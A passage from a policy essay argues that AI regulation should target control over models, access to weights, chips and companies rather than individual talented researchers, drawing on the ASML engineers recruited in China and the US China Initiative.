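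Tacit knowledge can also be built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first it worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but now anyone with a little training can do it with a machine. AI is an extreme case, because a trained model contains much of what its developers achieved. Someone who copies the model's weights doesn't need the skills that produced them.

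China's attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints the most advanced chips, is probably the best recent evidence that people with tacit knowledge matter. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never sold one to China. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), former ASML engineers built a prototype in Shenzhen by early 2025, and people familiar with the project thought it would have been nearly impossible without them. The recruits included recently retired Chinese-born engineers. Signing bonuses in China's wider recruitment drive started at about $420,000 to $700,000.

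ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but these are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 the company won $845 million in damages from a former engineer, who declared bankruptcy and continued to operate in Beijing. The project is also trying to depend less on its veterans. About 100 recent graduates take machine parts apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk.

The people who mattered in Shenzhen had worked on the right machine, but they didn't necessarily have the most impressive publications. An official trying to stop them from leaving would have learned more from ASML's staff list than from their citation records.

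### Costs of targeting the talented

A measure against a leading scientist can fail because someone else takes over the work, as newcomers often do when a star scientist dies. Such measures also give people a reason to hide who is important. The Soviet Union kept Korolev's name secret until he died in 1966, partly for fear of assassination. Some of the former ASML engineers in Shenzhen worked under false names. If researchers could lose the right to travel for publishing an important AI paper, some would stop publishing, and outsiders would know less about both the researchers and the risks.

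Restrictions can also stop people who are trying to reduce the danger. Any 2022 list of leading AI researchers based on past work would have included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio now leads a non-profit that works on safer systems. A rule that barred those listed from doing research or meeting foreign colleagues would have restricted two prominent critics of the race to build more powerful AI.

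Officials who can't measure inventiveness or disloyalty may end up using nationality or ancestry instead. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which was meant to catch economic spies. It also led to charges against academics over undisclosed links to China, and several of those cases failed. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and reported in 2023 that 72% didn't feel safe as researchers there and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Using nationality or ancestry in this way is unfair to people who have done nothing wrong, and it risks sending skilled researchers to China, the country the programme was supposed to protect against.

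### Control and access

Officials might regulate a particular person because they expect that person to invent something dangerous, or because the person can already do something dangerous, such as order a model's release, switch off its safeguards or copy its weights. The first reason depends on a forecast. For the second, officials can check today whether the person has these abilities, without knowing how original their past work is.

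Other industries already have rules of this kind. In the United States, people must pass a government background check before working with certain dangerous pathogens. At least two authorised people must be present when anyone handles a nuclear weapon. Chief executives of listed American companies must personally certify their financial reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

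An AI law could similarly make a named executive responsible for a company's safety tests and require two people to approve any copy of a model's weights. These duties would pass to whoever takes over the job, whereas restricting one inventor is pointless because another can take their place.

The number of people with access to a model's weights affects the risk of theft even if none of them is a star. If 1,000 employees can copy the weights and each independently has a 0.1% chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With only 100 employees, it falls to about 10%. Limiting access therefore lowers the risk even if the company can't tell who would steal the weights, and the thief could be a technician who has never published a paper.

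Rules based on control have problems too. A company can name an executive who has little real power, or blame a junior employee for a decision its leaders made. Background checks can reproduce the same prejudices as travel bans. The Netherlands plans to require screening of people with access to sensitive technology, partly to find those whom a foreign government might pressure. Officials could easily treat having relatives in China as sufficient evidence of that risk. Background checks also don't cover AI agents, which may have access to a company's systems.

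Someone who takes a powerful job can fairly be asked to accept extra duties in return, and can give up both the job and the duties by resigning. A scientist whom officials consider too inventive has no comparable way to escape such duties.

### Chips, companies and models

Like rules about control, rules about chips, companies and models have the advantage that they don't depend on identifying the next great inventor. Chips are the easiest of these to count. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and developers need very large numbers of them, so a limit on chips affects whoever does the research. Computing power has also predicted fairly well which companies stay near the front in AI.

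American export controls on chips and chipmaking tools have slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency, according to people who spoke to Reuters. But the chip rules have to keep changing as companies find other suppliers or rent computing power abroad. They also do little about a capability that can run on ordinary machines.

Rules for AI companies apply regardless of who works there. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and adds further duties for models that pose systemic risks. It presumes that a model poses such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks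 and report serious incidents. It also protects individual employees who report dangers.

The training threshold is crude, because a smaller model may still be dangerous. Rules that depend on tests of what a model can do avoid this problem, but the tests can miss abilities, and they come too late for a model whose weights are already public. Even so, testing a model is a more direct way for a regulator to measure its danger than guessing from its designers' past papers.

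Measures aimed at knowledge and equipment can also make up for each other's failures. ASML couldn't stop its former engineers from helping build the machine in Shenzhen. But the project has struggled to get optics as good as those from the German company Zeiss, and Reuters later described the machine as still years from production.
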